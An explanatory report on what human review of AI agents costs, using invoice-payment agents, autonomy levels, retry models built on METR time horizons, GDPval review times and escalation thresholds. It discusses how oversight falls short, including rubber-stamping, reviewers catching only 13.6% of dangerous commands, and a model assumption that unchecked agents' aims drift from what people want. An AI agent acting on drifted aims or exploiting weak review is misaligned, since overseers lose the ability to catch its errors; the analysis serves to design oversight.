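# The cost of human oversight and how it limits the autonomy of AI agents

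## What it costs to have a person check an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, sending messages or updating records. Agents make mistakes, some of them expensive, so the organisations that use them have people review the work. A reviewer checks an action, a plan or a finished piece of work and can approve, correct or reject it. Review takes time, and agents now act much faster than people can read, so organisations have to weigh the reviewer's time against the harm that review prevents.

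Paying suppliers is a useful example because the stakes are clear and companies already use agents for it. When an invoice arrives, someone compares the supplier, amount and bank account with the purchase order, confirms that the right manager agreed to the purchase, and adds the invoice to a batch of payments. Coupa (2026), which sells purchasing and payment software, reported in August that its agent had run fourteen such batches in five weeks, with 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. The agent does not send the money. A person or a separate system must approve each batch first, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, a trade-press article based on the same release.

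### Where a person can check

Besides approving the finished batch, a reviewer could approve each action as the agent works, such as changing a record or adding a payment. In the process that *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes, the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the relevant context, records the decision, and then resumes according to the answer. This check can stop a mistake before it has any effect, including one that would never show in the result. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 software developers who use coding agents, separates reviewing code from approving actions because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, and the finished code will look the same. But approving every action can mean a large number of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)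 estimates that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

A plan gives the reviewer less to read. Before the agent starts, the reviewer can check which invoices the batch will include and what the agent will do with any that don't match their purchase orders. People also seem to engage more with plans. In Anthropic's figures, users reject 39% of plans and 3% of requests to approve a single action. This gap doesn't prove that plan review catches more errors, because a plan offers more to disagree with and most single actions are probably harmless. The agent may also depart from a plan after it is approved.

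Reviewing a finished batch saves time only to the extent that the reviewer looks at less than all of it. Coupa's batches averaged about 171 payments. A reviewer who spends 90 seconds on a batch of that size gives each payment about half a second, while spending 90 seconds on each payment would take more than four hours.

The company could also pay first and check a sample the next month. It could choose how much to spend on the sample, which would give an estimate of how often the agent errs, but the money would already be gone. This approach suits work that people can undo, and a payment to a fraudster's account is much harder to reverse than an edit to a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, though an AI model classified the actions and the sample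 leaned heavily towards software work.

In practice, people combine these approaches. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, who restricted agents before the work began, planned with them, watched them run and reviewed the results. A company that bars its agent from adding new suppliers spends time on that restriction once, rather than on every invoice. It can then let routine invoices through and have the agent send unusual ones to a person, which is called escalation. PYMNTS suggests that people might still check invoices when a supplier has suddenly changed its bank account, the amount is much larger than usual, or nobody has paid the payee before.

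### The parts of the cost

Wages are the easiest part of the cost to count. Suppose a check takes 90 seconds and a reviewer costs 80 dollars an hour. Each check then costs 2 dollars, so 1,000 checks a day cost 2,000 dollars and take 25 hours of work.

Checks in practice can be quicker. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice-processing system in commercial use in which a person spends about 45 seconds on each flagged document, compared with about 120 seconds to process an invoice entirely by hand. The reviewer's screen shows the document beside the extracted data and highlights the doubtful fields. In a test on 100 documents, the system got 92.5% right with automated checks alone and 98.5% with human correction. If a person had spent 45 seconds on each of the 100 documents, the review would have cost 100 dollars at the wage above, or about 17 dollars for each of the six additional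 correct documents, which is worth paying only if a wrong invoice costs more than that.

Running the agent usually costs very little compared with having a person check it. *From Code to Requirements* (2026) gives an extreme case, a system of agents that recovers business rules from a company's existing software. It puts human review at 18 hours, or 1,044 dollars at 58 dollars an hour, and language model use at 1.18 dollars, excluding the one-off cost of setting up the system. Coupa reports that one customer spent about 27 dollars on AI credits and saved 2,000 dollars of staff time in a week. These are a vendor's figures for a single customer, but they give a sense of scale, since a thousand 90-second checks would use up the whole saving.

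The agent also loses time waiting for review. The check itself takes 90 seconds, but a request may sit in someone's queue for hours. Such a delay can forfeit the discount that suppliers often offer for early payment. On a payment of 8,400 dollars, about the average in Coupa's batches, missing a 2% discount would cost 168 dollars, or 84 times the price of the check. Better software can reduce this loss without adding reviewers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a modelling study of several agents that share one person's attention, recommends letting an agent do other work while its question waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

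Reviewers who have other work lose time getting back to it after a check, as well as the time the check takes. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption when fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture or security. At 80 dollars an hour, each interruption costs between 13 and 80 dollars, on top of 2 dollars for the check. These figures come from programming and may not apply to an accounts department. A clerk who keeps the morning free for approvals avoids most of this loss, but the agent then has to wait until morning.

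A reviewer also has to reconstruct the context. An invoice that is 400 dollars higher than its purchase order may be an error, a fraud or a price change that someone agreed by email in March, and the reviewer has to investigate to find out which. Among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and 58% said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. An average time per check doesn't show how much this work varies. Most invoices may need a glance and a few may need half an hour, and those few are likely to be the ones the company wanted a reviewer for. Review probably also takes longer when the agent has worked alone for longer, because there is more to reconstruct.

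Finally, reviewers sometimes reject correct work. The supplier goes unpaid, and somebody has to find out why. If 980 of the day's 1,000 invoices are right and reviewers wrongly stop 1% of those, roughly ten invoices have to be sorted out. At a quarter of an hour each, that adds about 200 dollars to the 2,000-dollar bill, before any late fees.

### Levels of autonomy and the time each one takes

How many of these costs a company bears depends on the agent's autonomy level, which is how much the agent may do before a person has to decide or check. Scales of autonomy are older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, including how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents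 by risk, traces graduated scales of automation back to their ten-level scale. The levels of driving automation used for cars are a later example.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. A company can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow, simple task. It can therefore set autonomy to match the review it can afford, rather than accept whatever level the technology permits.

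At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on request. Our clerk would go through the invoices as before and ask the agent to find a purchase order or read a blurred scan. The help saves some time, but the job still takes nearly as much human time as it would without the agent.

A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. The clerk might hand over the routine invoices, keep the disputed ones, and take back any that go wrong. The clerk spends fewer hours because the two work in parallel, but still has to follow the task throughout. Feng and colleagues expect the user and agent to communicate most often in this arrangement.

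When the user acts as a consultant, the agent leads the work and asks the person for expertise or preferences, such as which of two suppliers to pay first when cash is short. Each consultation may be brief, but someone who knows the answer must be available when the agent reaches the question.

The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot continue alone, because it lacks a password, has hit a failure or needs consent for a consequential action. Coupa's payment agent is close to this level when a person releases the batches. Each decision can take very little time, which creates a risk of rubber-stamping, or approval without examination. Feng and colleagues ask how to prevent this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that formal descriptions of such roles leave out the mental work. To approve well, a person needs more than 90 seconds,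 because they have to judge each decision as an expert would, foresee side effects, follow a plan of many steps and remember what the agent has already done.

An observer can only read the agent's logs and shut it down. Individual invoices take no human time, but watching the logs does, and an emergency switch is of little use if nobody is watching.

Human time depends as much on the number of approvals as on the person's role, so it does not fall steadily from one role to the next. An approver who must sign off 1,000 payments a day at 90 seconds each needs 25 hours, possibly more than a collaborator would spend on the same payments. A company can also set different levels of autonomy for different parts of a job. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time. The payment agent might read invoices without review,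 need approval to release a batch, and leave all changes of bank account to the clerk.

### Reliability and the limits of reviewer time

To compare such arrangements one needs a measure of the result. System reliability is the share of cases that the agent and its reviewers, taken together, handle correctly. It depends partly on the detection rate, the share of faulty items that a reviewer catches. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *r* the share of cases that people review, and *d* the detection rate. If the company picks cases for review at random, and reviewers correct what they catch and reject nothing that was right, then

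system reliability = 1 − *e*(1 − *rd*).

Suppose the agent gets 20 invoices in 1,000 wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the faulty ones they see. Without review, 98% of the invoices are correct. Reviewing half of them raises that to 98.7%, and reviewing all of them raises it to 99.4%. Full review catches 14 errors and costs $2,000, or about $143 per error caught. Paid testers in an Anthropic experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the reviewers did no better, they would catch fewer than three errors for the same $2,000.

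A system that picks out its doubtful cases well can reach the same reliability with less human review than one that selects cases at random. An agent's accuracy when it works alone is therefore an incomplete guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a system reliability of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At 1,000 cases a day and 2 dollars a check, the difference would be 192 dollars a day.

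The formula allows any value of *r*, but staffing limits it. An oversight budget is the reviewer time available in a period, at a stated quality of review. Two clerks who can each review carefully for six hours a day have a budget of 12 hours, enough for 480 checks of 90 seconds. The definition includes quality because the same clerks could check all 1,000 invoices at 43 seconds each, but would presumably miss more errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer at each tier of risk. It also recommends testing review quality by having managers slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. When requests exceed the budget, the organisation should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Requests probably already exceed the budget in many software teams. Jarmak notes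 that review capacity was scarce in large organisations before agents began to write code, and 69% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents produce.

A constraint is binding if it limits the result now. If only 300 invoices a day needed a check, the two clerks would have time to spare and a third would add nothing. With 1,000 invoices, the clerks' time is a binding constraint. An extra hour of careful review may then be worth more than the 80 dollars it costs, and economists call the excess a shadow price. Unless the company hires more clerks, pays late or lets its clerks hurry, the agent alone will approve at least 520 invoices a day, and the clerks will miss some errors in the other 480. When review is costly, limited and imperfect, how much autonomy is justified depends on which invoices go unchecked and how much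 damage a wrong one can do.

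## Economic models of when checking costs more than doing the work

Checking an agent's work can take longer than doing the work. In the invoice system that Gosmar and Zenezini describe, one check takes a little over a third as long as processing the invoice by hand, so an invoice checked three times takes more human time than one processed without an agent. The risk is greater for longer work such as a financial report, because each check may take hours and the agent may fail several times before a reviewer can accept the report.

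### The gap between automation and verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the broadest version of the argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do most of the intellectual work people do, growth will depend less on how much work machines can do than on how much of it people can check. The argument is theoretical and starts from two costs for every kind of task.

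The first is the cost of having a machine do the task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge).

The other is the cost of finding out whether the machine did it properly:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience.

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether a result is good. It is milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience is the reviewer's expertise, which lets them judge a result without waiting for the outcome. Companies automate a task if that costs less than the human wage. They check the result if verification costs less than a verification budget, the most anyone is willing to pay for the check.

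Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of task. Agents can do 70 of them more cheaply than people can, and people can afford to check 50. Both are true of 40. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between 70 and 50 the measurability gap, here 20 points. This understates how many kinds of task are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, which is 30. As computing power grows, the 70 rises towards 100. If people can still afford to check only 50, half of all kinds of task end up automated and unchecked.

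They expect the 50 to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing it. In the simplified version of their model, long-run experience is proportional to the hours people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. Halving those hours eventually halves experience, which doubles the cost of verification if the wage stays the same. To support this, they cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That is evidence that companies are hiring fewer beginners, but it doesn't yet show that experts have become worse at checking.

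The conclusion depends most on the assumption that unverified agent work adds nothing to output. An agent that paid 980 of 1,000 invoices correctly, with nobody checking, would count as producing nothing. The model also assumes that unverified agents use up capital to the extent that their aims have drifted from what people want. If the aims matched perfectly, this waste would disappear, but the unchecked work would still count for nothing. Treating unchecked work as worthless may be a fair approximation where one hidden error can ruin the whole product, as in a bridge design, but it greatly undervalues work such as paying ordinary invoices.

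The cost to verify is also unusual in that it includes the whole feedback delay. A clerk can check a bank account in 90 seconds, but a fraud may only surface a month later, when the real supplier asks to be paid. Catalini and colleagues count that month because someone is liable for the payment the whole time. Their measure therefore combines the cost of checking with the cost of bearing risk, so work with slow feedback looks expensive to check even when the check is quick.

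The model takes the wage and the verification budget as given, though the paper notes that both could change. Laws that made companies pay for their agents' mistakes would raise the budget, and better monitoring tools would shorten the delay. An MIT Sloan press release, *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), goes further than the model by describing the time a person needs for checking as fixed by biology. The paper also assumes that an AI checker shares the agent's blind spots, so automating the checks would not remove the need for human ones.

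Even with all of these assumptions, the equations support a prediction of slower growth better than the paper's claim that verification capacity strictly caps what agents can add. If 40% of agent labour is verifiable, doubling the number of agents doubles the verified labour. Growth slows because each additional agent adds less when combined with a limited amount of human direction, and because unverified agents consume capital. The test for whether people can verify a task also compares the cost of one check with the budget for it. It doesn't account for whether there are enough reviewers for all the checks, which was the problem for the two clerks with 1,000 invoices.

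### The cost of trying again

Suppose a person reviews an agent's result on a task, and the agent starts again whenever the result is wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average. If one review takes a fraction *f* of the time a person would need to do the task, reviewing every attempt takes *f*/*p* of that time on average. At equal wages, review alone costs more than human work when *p* is less than *f*. For example, if a review takes a fifth as long as the task, the agent has to succeed at least one time in five for review to cost no more than having a person do the task.

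Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. The nonprofit METR measures this by giving AI systems tasks that skilled people have also done. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon, or T50, as the task length, in human working time, at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time.

The horizon alone doesn't give the success rate on a task twice as long. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might face the same risk of failure in every hour of work, like a radioactive atom that may decay at any moment. Its success rate would then be 50% at one T50, 25% at two and about 6% at four. Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data and found that a falling risk fits about as well, so that an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each later hour. Both versions fit in one formula, where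 *t* is the length of the task and *k* sets the shape of the decline:

expected attempts = exp(ln 2 × (*t*/T50)^*k*).

Ord's version has *k* = 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* for leading models ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9. With *k* = 0.7, the success rate is 32% on tasks two horizons long and 16% on tasks four horizons long, so an agent is more likely to complete long tasks than under Ord's version but still needs several attempts.

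With *k* = 0.7, an agent with a T50 of five hours would succeed at an eight-hour task 38% of the time and need 2.6 attempts on average. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leader on METR's tasks in January 2026, at roughly five hours. If the agent takes 80 steps for each hour of human-equivalent work, at 22 cents a step, computing costs 369 dollars. If a reviewer paid 150 dollars an hour spends a fifth of the task's length on each attempt, review costs 629 dollars. The total is 998 dollars, compared with 1,200 dollars for a person to do the work. Because most of the total pays for human time, halving the price of computing would save only 185 dollars.

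### The longest task worth delegating

Setting the cost of review equal to the cost of human work gives the longest task for which retrying can pay, even if computing is free:

longest task = T50 × (ln(1/*f*) / ln 2)^(1/*k*).

With *f* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.7, the limit is about 3.3 times the horizon, or 17 hours for the agent in the example. Horizons have since grown. Cotra, who works at METR, reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At 27 hours, the limit is about 90 hours, a little over two working weeks.

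The limit depends a great deal on how thorough the review is. These figures, in hours, all use *k* = 0.7.

| Review time as a share of the task | Limit with a T50 of 5 hours | Limit with a T50 of 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 150 |
| 20% | 17 | 90 |
| 30% | 11 | 59 |
| 50% | 5 | 27 |

Better agents also need less review on a task of a given length. An agent with a 27-hour horizon needs 1.3 attempts at the eight-hour task and 323 dollars of review, about half the earlier figure. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, and the limit doubles with them. This seems to conflict with Catalini and colleagues, who argue that better machines make the shortage of checking worse. But the retry model assumes a fixed list of tasks, whereas they expect companies to use better agents for more kinds of work. Both could be right if the number of tasks grows faster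 than the checking needed on each one falls.

The 90-hour figure is rough. It ranges from 69 to 110 hours as *k* goes from 0.9 to 0.6. The horizon is also uncertain, partly because METR often has only a few human attempts to estimate how long a task takes. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in these times could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. ErnestScribbler's blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applying that factor to the November figure would put the limit anywhere from 39 to 207 hours.

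Difficulty may also not grow with task length along one smooth curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A formula that extrapolates a success rate from 27 hours to 90 assumes that difficulty keeps rising in the same way, and there are few tasks of that length to test it on.

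More seriously, the 27-hour horizon and the 20% review time probably belong to different kinds of work. The horizon comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as programs that either pass a set of tests or fail, and reviewing those can take almost no time. Review takes a fifth of the task time when someone has to read and judge the result, and agents do worse at that kind of work. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If *p* is close to zero for such designs, the time spent reviewing them is wasted.

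Figures from inside companies point the same way. When OpenAI's staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents finish 46% of them, as The Rundown AI reported in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a T50 of a little under three hours for this work, and a limit of about ten hours instead of 90. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at an 80% success rate and found that those extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The internal tasks are probably messier, and the companies may define success differently, so the ratios are hard to interpret exactly. Even so, it would not be safe to plan on 90 hours for work that a person has to judge.

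 A manager who needs that judgement should plan on something much closer to ten.

The limit applies to the length of work between checks, so a company can avoid it by dividing the job. At a 27-hour horizon, a 90-hour job done in one piece would need about 90 hours of review. The same job would need about 25 hours of review if it were split into nine ten-hour pieces and the agent redid any failed piece before continuing. This only works if a reviewer can judge each piece on its own. That may be possible for chapters of a manual, but an early design decision in a software project may not look wrong until much later.

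### Review times measured in GDPval

The review fraction is an input to the retry model, and OpenAI measured one for GDPval, a benchmark built from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared AI systems' work with a professional's on 220 tasks. Professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at median wages. Experts took 109 minutes to assess a result, worth $86. Review therefore took 27% as long as doing the work, which would lower the limit from 90 hours to 67 at a 27-hour horizon.

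Their formula for trying the AI once, and doing the task by hand if the result isn't good enough, is

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the AI's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the time a person needs and *w* the AI's win rate, the share of tasks on which experts preferred its work to the professional's. If the expert instead keeps retrying until a result is good enough, the expected time is (*M* + *R*)/*w*. Either way, using the AI saves time only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*. This is the condition from the retry model with the AI's working time added, so a company that gives up after one failure faces the same break-even point as one that never gives up.

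With older models, the time spent on review and retries cancelled out the speed advantage. GPT-4o produced its work 327 times faster than a professional but won only 12.5% of the time, so an expert who kept retrying with it would have taken more than twice as long as one working alone. With o4-mini, which won 29.1% of the time, the expert would have taken about as long as working alone. GPT-5 won 39% of the time and was 90 times faster on its own, but only 1.39 times faster counting review and retries.

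Newer models would do better, but checking time limits the gain. Even if an AI never failed and took no time, an expert who spent 109 minutes checking each 404-minute task would be only 3.7 times faster than one working alone. This limit is the part of the argument by Catalini and colleagues that holds without their stronger assumptions. As long as people check everything, exceeding it requires quicker checks.

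The 27% is uncertain. The experts were grading for a research project, and a manager deciding whether to use a report might read it faster or more carefully. Another table in the paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours for the same tasks, which would reduce the fraction to 19%.

### Missed failures, quick checks and usable drafts

In both calculations, the reviewer notices every failure. If reviewers in the eight-hour example caught only 70% of failed attempts and accepted the rest, the agent would need fewer attempts, and the total cost would fall from $998 to $671. But about a third of the accepted work would be wrong. Poor review therefore appears to save money unless the calculation includes the damage from those errors. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that includes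 giving a wrong diagnosis or advising someone to commit fraud.

The retry model also assumes that review time grows in proportion to task length, which we can't tell from an average of 109 minutes. If a set of tests let someone check any piece of work in one hour, the limit for a 27-hour horizon would be about 130 hours at the example's computing price, and computing would be the main cost. If review time instead grew faster than task length, the limit would be lower than the formula suggests.

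Repeated attempts may not be equally likely to succeed, either. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% on the other half. If every task had the average success rate of 50%, the agent would need two attempts per task on average. It actually needs 5.6, because the hard tasks take ten each on average. Someone who recognises a hard task early can avoid most of those attempts by doing the task themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues expect later attempts to go better, since professionals improve their instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing.

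Finally, both models treat failed work as worthless, which is probably too pessimistic. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 results that had lost to a professional's, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. They considered most of the others usable but weaker, and preferred some to the professional's version. If a company accepted everything except the bad and catastrophic results, GPT-5's advantage with retries would rise from 1.39 times to roughly 2.9 times, though not every client would accept this lower standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer AI models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

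The comparison also counts review time for GPT-5 but not for the human professional, although companies check people's work too. If the professional's work needed the same 109 minutes of review, GPT-5's advantage at the original standard would be about 1.8 times instead of 1.39.

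## Deciding which actions are worth a person's time

The usual way to choose which actions go unchecked is to compare the cost of a check with the loss it is expected to prevent.

### The value of a single check

Suppose an action is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong action that goes through costs *L* dollars. A check costs *c*, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of wrong actions. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the company pays *c* and still loses *L* whenever the action is wrong and the reviewer misses it, which comes to *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The check pays for itself when

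*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the value of the check. Dividing both sides by *dL* gives the escalation threshold, *c*/(*dL*). An action should go to a person if its probability of error is above this threshold.

If a check costs 2 dollars, a wrong payment costs 500 dollars and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, checking saves more than it costs when the agent gets more than 0.5% of payments wrong. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, that threshold rises to about 2.9%. For an agent that gets 2% of invoices wrong, each check saves an average of 8 dollars with the better reviewer but only 1.36 dollars with the worse one, which is less than the check costs.

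A company with poor reviewers should ask them to check less, or it could spend the money on making them better. A check that took three times as long and cost 6 dollars would still be worth making on these invoices if it raised *d* to 0.8.

The formula leaves out correct payments that the reviewer wrongly stops. At the earlier figures of 1% of correct payments stopped and a quarter of an hour lost on each, including them raises the threshold only from 0.5% to 0.55%. The effect would be larger with a reviewer who wrongly stopped payments more often.

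### Rejecting, acting and asking

The rule is much older than AI agents. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best policy for a pattern-recognition program that can reject a case instead of classifying it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* restates the policy as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed cost of rejection. The calculation does not depend on who handles the rejected case. If a human reviewer does, Chow's rule is the formula above with *d* = 1.

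DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same rule to agents built on language models. The agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*. This threshold is 99.6% for the payment agent and 75% for work in which an error costs four times as much as a check.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) uses the example of LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule any meetings it found there. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then compared the expected utility of acting, asking and doing nothing. The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The comparison produces two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

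The payment agent could use the same method for an invoice that might be a duplicate. Suppose paying a duplicate costs 500 dollars, ignoring a genuine invoice costs 20 dollars, and asking the clerk, who is always right, costs 2 dollars. The agent should ignore the invoice if the chance that it is genuine is below 10%, pay it if the chance is above 99.6%, and otherwise ask the clerk.

Horvitz also let the utilities depend on what the user was doing, because an unwanted offer of help is worse for someone who is concentrating. If the clerk is busy and an interruption costs 15 dollars, the agent should ask only when the chance is between 75% and 97%. Designers can skip the calculation and set thresholds by hand, but Horvitz points out that any threshold implies a set of utilities.

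### Learning when to defer

A fixed penalty for rejection treats the reviewer as equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped this assumption and called the result learning to defer. They imagine a program that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. Chow's rule would send these cases to the doctor because the program is unsure. A program that has learned to defer would keep them and pass on more of the cases the doctor is good at. Madras and colleagues proved that rejection with a fixed penalty is the special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every case.

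Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all errors cost the same and review is free, a program should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the program to be right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, adds a price for handing over, in a model where a small AI system can pass its work to a stronger one. The small system should hand over when its chance of success is lower than the stronger one's by more than the price divided by the cost of an error. If handing over costs $2 and an error costs $500, the gap has to be more than 0.4 percentage points.

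In these models the expert decides each case from scratch, so they can replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that reviewing a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on that set than the program. In its test on a program that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon, the reviewer had to be more than about 93% accurate to improve the results. Likewise, if a payment agent is 98% accurate, a clerk who decides every invoice from scratch with 97% accuracy would make the results worse. Real reviewers probably do something between deciding from scratch and only looking for mistakes.

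The threshold also depends on what the agent proposes to do. In their main scenario, Yu and colleagues count a missed warm day as 100, a false alarm as 3 and a review as 1. With a perfect reviewer, a person should check a prediction of safe water if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a warning only if that chance exceeds 33%. If wrongly holding back an invoice costs 20 dollars, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors should check the agent's decision to hold one only if its chance of being wrong exceeds 12.5%. For a decision to pay, the threshold is 0.5%.

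### More worthwhile checks than time

The rule so far has been to make a check whenever its value exceeds its cost, but reviewers may not have time for all of those checks. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, an error costs 500 dollars, and reviewers catch 80% of errors.

| Actions a day | Chance of error | Value of a check | Value after the 2-dollar cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | $40 | $38 |
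| 150 | 2% | $8 | $6 |
| 800 | 0.2% | $0.80 | −$1.20 |

Only the first 200 actions are worth checking. Checking them catches 6.4 of the 9.6 errors expected each day. Checking the other 800 would catch about 1.3 more errors and save $640, but it would cost $1,600.

If the company has time for 120 checks, it should check the 50 riskiest actions and any 70 of the next 150. One more check would prevent 8 dollars of expected loss and cost 2 dollars, so the shadow price of a check is 6 dollars. If the company has time for 250 checks, 50 would go unused, so the shadow price would be zero.

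The general derivation starts with *N* available checks and a value *v* for checking each action. The company wants the largest possible sum of *v* − *c* over the actions it checks, subject to checking no more than *N*. Instead of imposing the limit directly, it can add a charge λ to every check. Each action then becomes a separate decision, and the company checks it if

*v* > *c* + λ.

The right charge is the lowest one at which the company wants no more than *N* checks. In the example, 200 actions are worth checking if the charge is below 6 dollars, and 50 are if it is between 6 and 38 dollars. At exactly 6 dollars, the company is indifferent about checking the middle group, so it can check 70 actions from that group and use all 120 checks. This charge raises the escalation threshold from 0.5% to (2 + 6)/400, or 2%.

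*UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models whose errors vary in seriousness, proves the same equivalence for a budget that limits how many answerable questions a system may refuse. A fixed penalty for each unnecessary refusal has the same effect as that limit. In *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026), which concerns who should receive a costly treatment, the charge likewise measures the value of a slightly larger budget.

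The company can also use the shadow price to decide how much reviewer time to buy. At 90 seconds a check, an extra hour costs 80 dollars in wages and allows 40 more checks, worth 320 dollars. A second extra hour is worth the same, but a third is worth nothing because all 200 worthwhile checks are already done. Yu and colleagues prove that the value of each additional hour never rises, provided the amount a check saves doesn't depend on what else is checked.

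When checks take different amounts of time, the company should rank them by value per minute. This ranking can miss the best set when there are only a few long checks. Suppose a clerk has 30 minutes left and can make either one 20-minute check worth 100 dollars or two 15-minute checks worth 70 dollars each. The ranking picks the 20-minute check, although the other two are worth 140 dollars together. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, note that finding the exact best set is a knapsack problem, the standard puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a limited space. With hundreds of 90-second checks, the ranking comes close enough to the best set.

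Park and colleagues also consider whether a reviewer can fix the error. On 720 answers, half with planted errors, they compared ranking by risk alone with ranking by risk, fixability and severity. They used each method to choose 144 answers for review, and the two sets contained almost the same number of errors. But reviewers could have fixed about 102 of the errors in the second set and 43 in the first. The second method left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because many of them were hard to fix. Requiring approval before an action partly avoids this problem, since the reviewer can refuse a bad payment without knowing the right one.

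A company can also shorten checks instead of dropping them. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), each extra minute of review removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If each minute halves the risk and costs 1.33 dollars in wages, a 500-dollar action with a 10% chance of error is worth 4.7 minutes of review, and one with a 2% chance is worth 2.4. If a shortage of reviewers made each minute four times as valuable, the review times would fall to 2.7 minutes and about 20 seconds.

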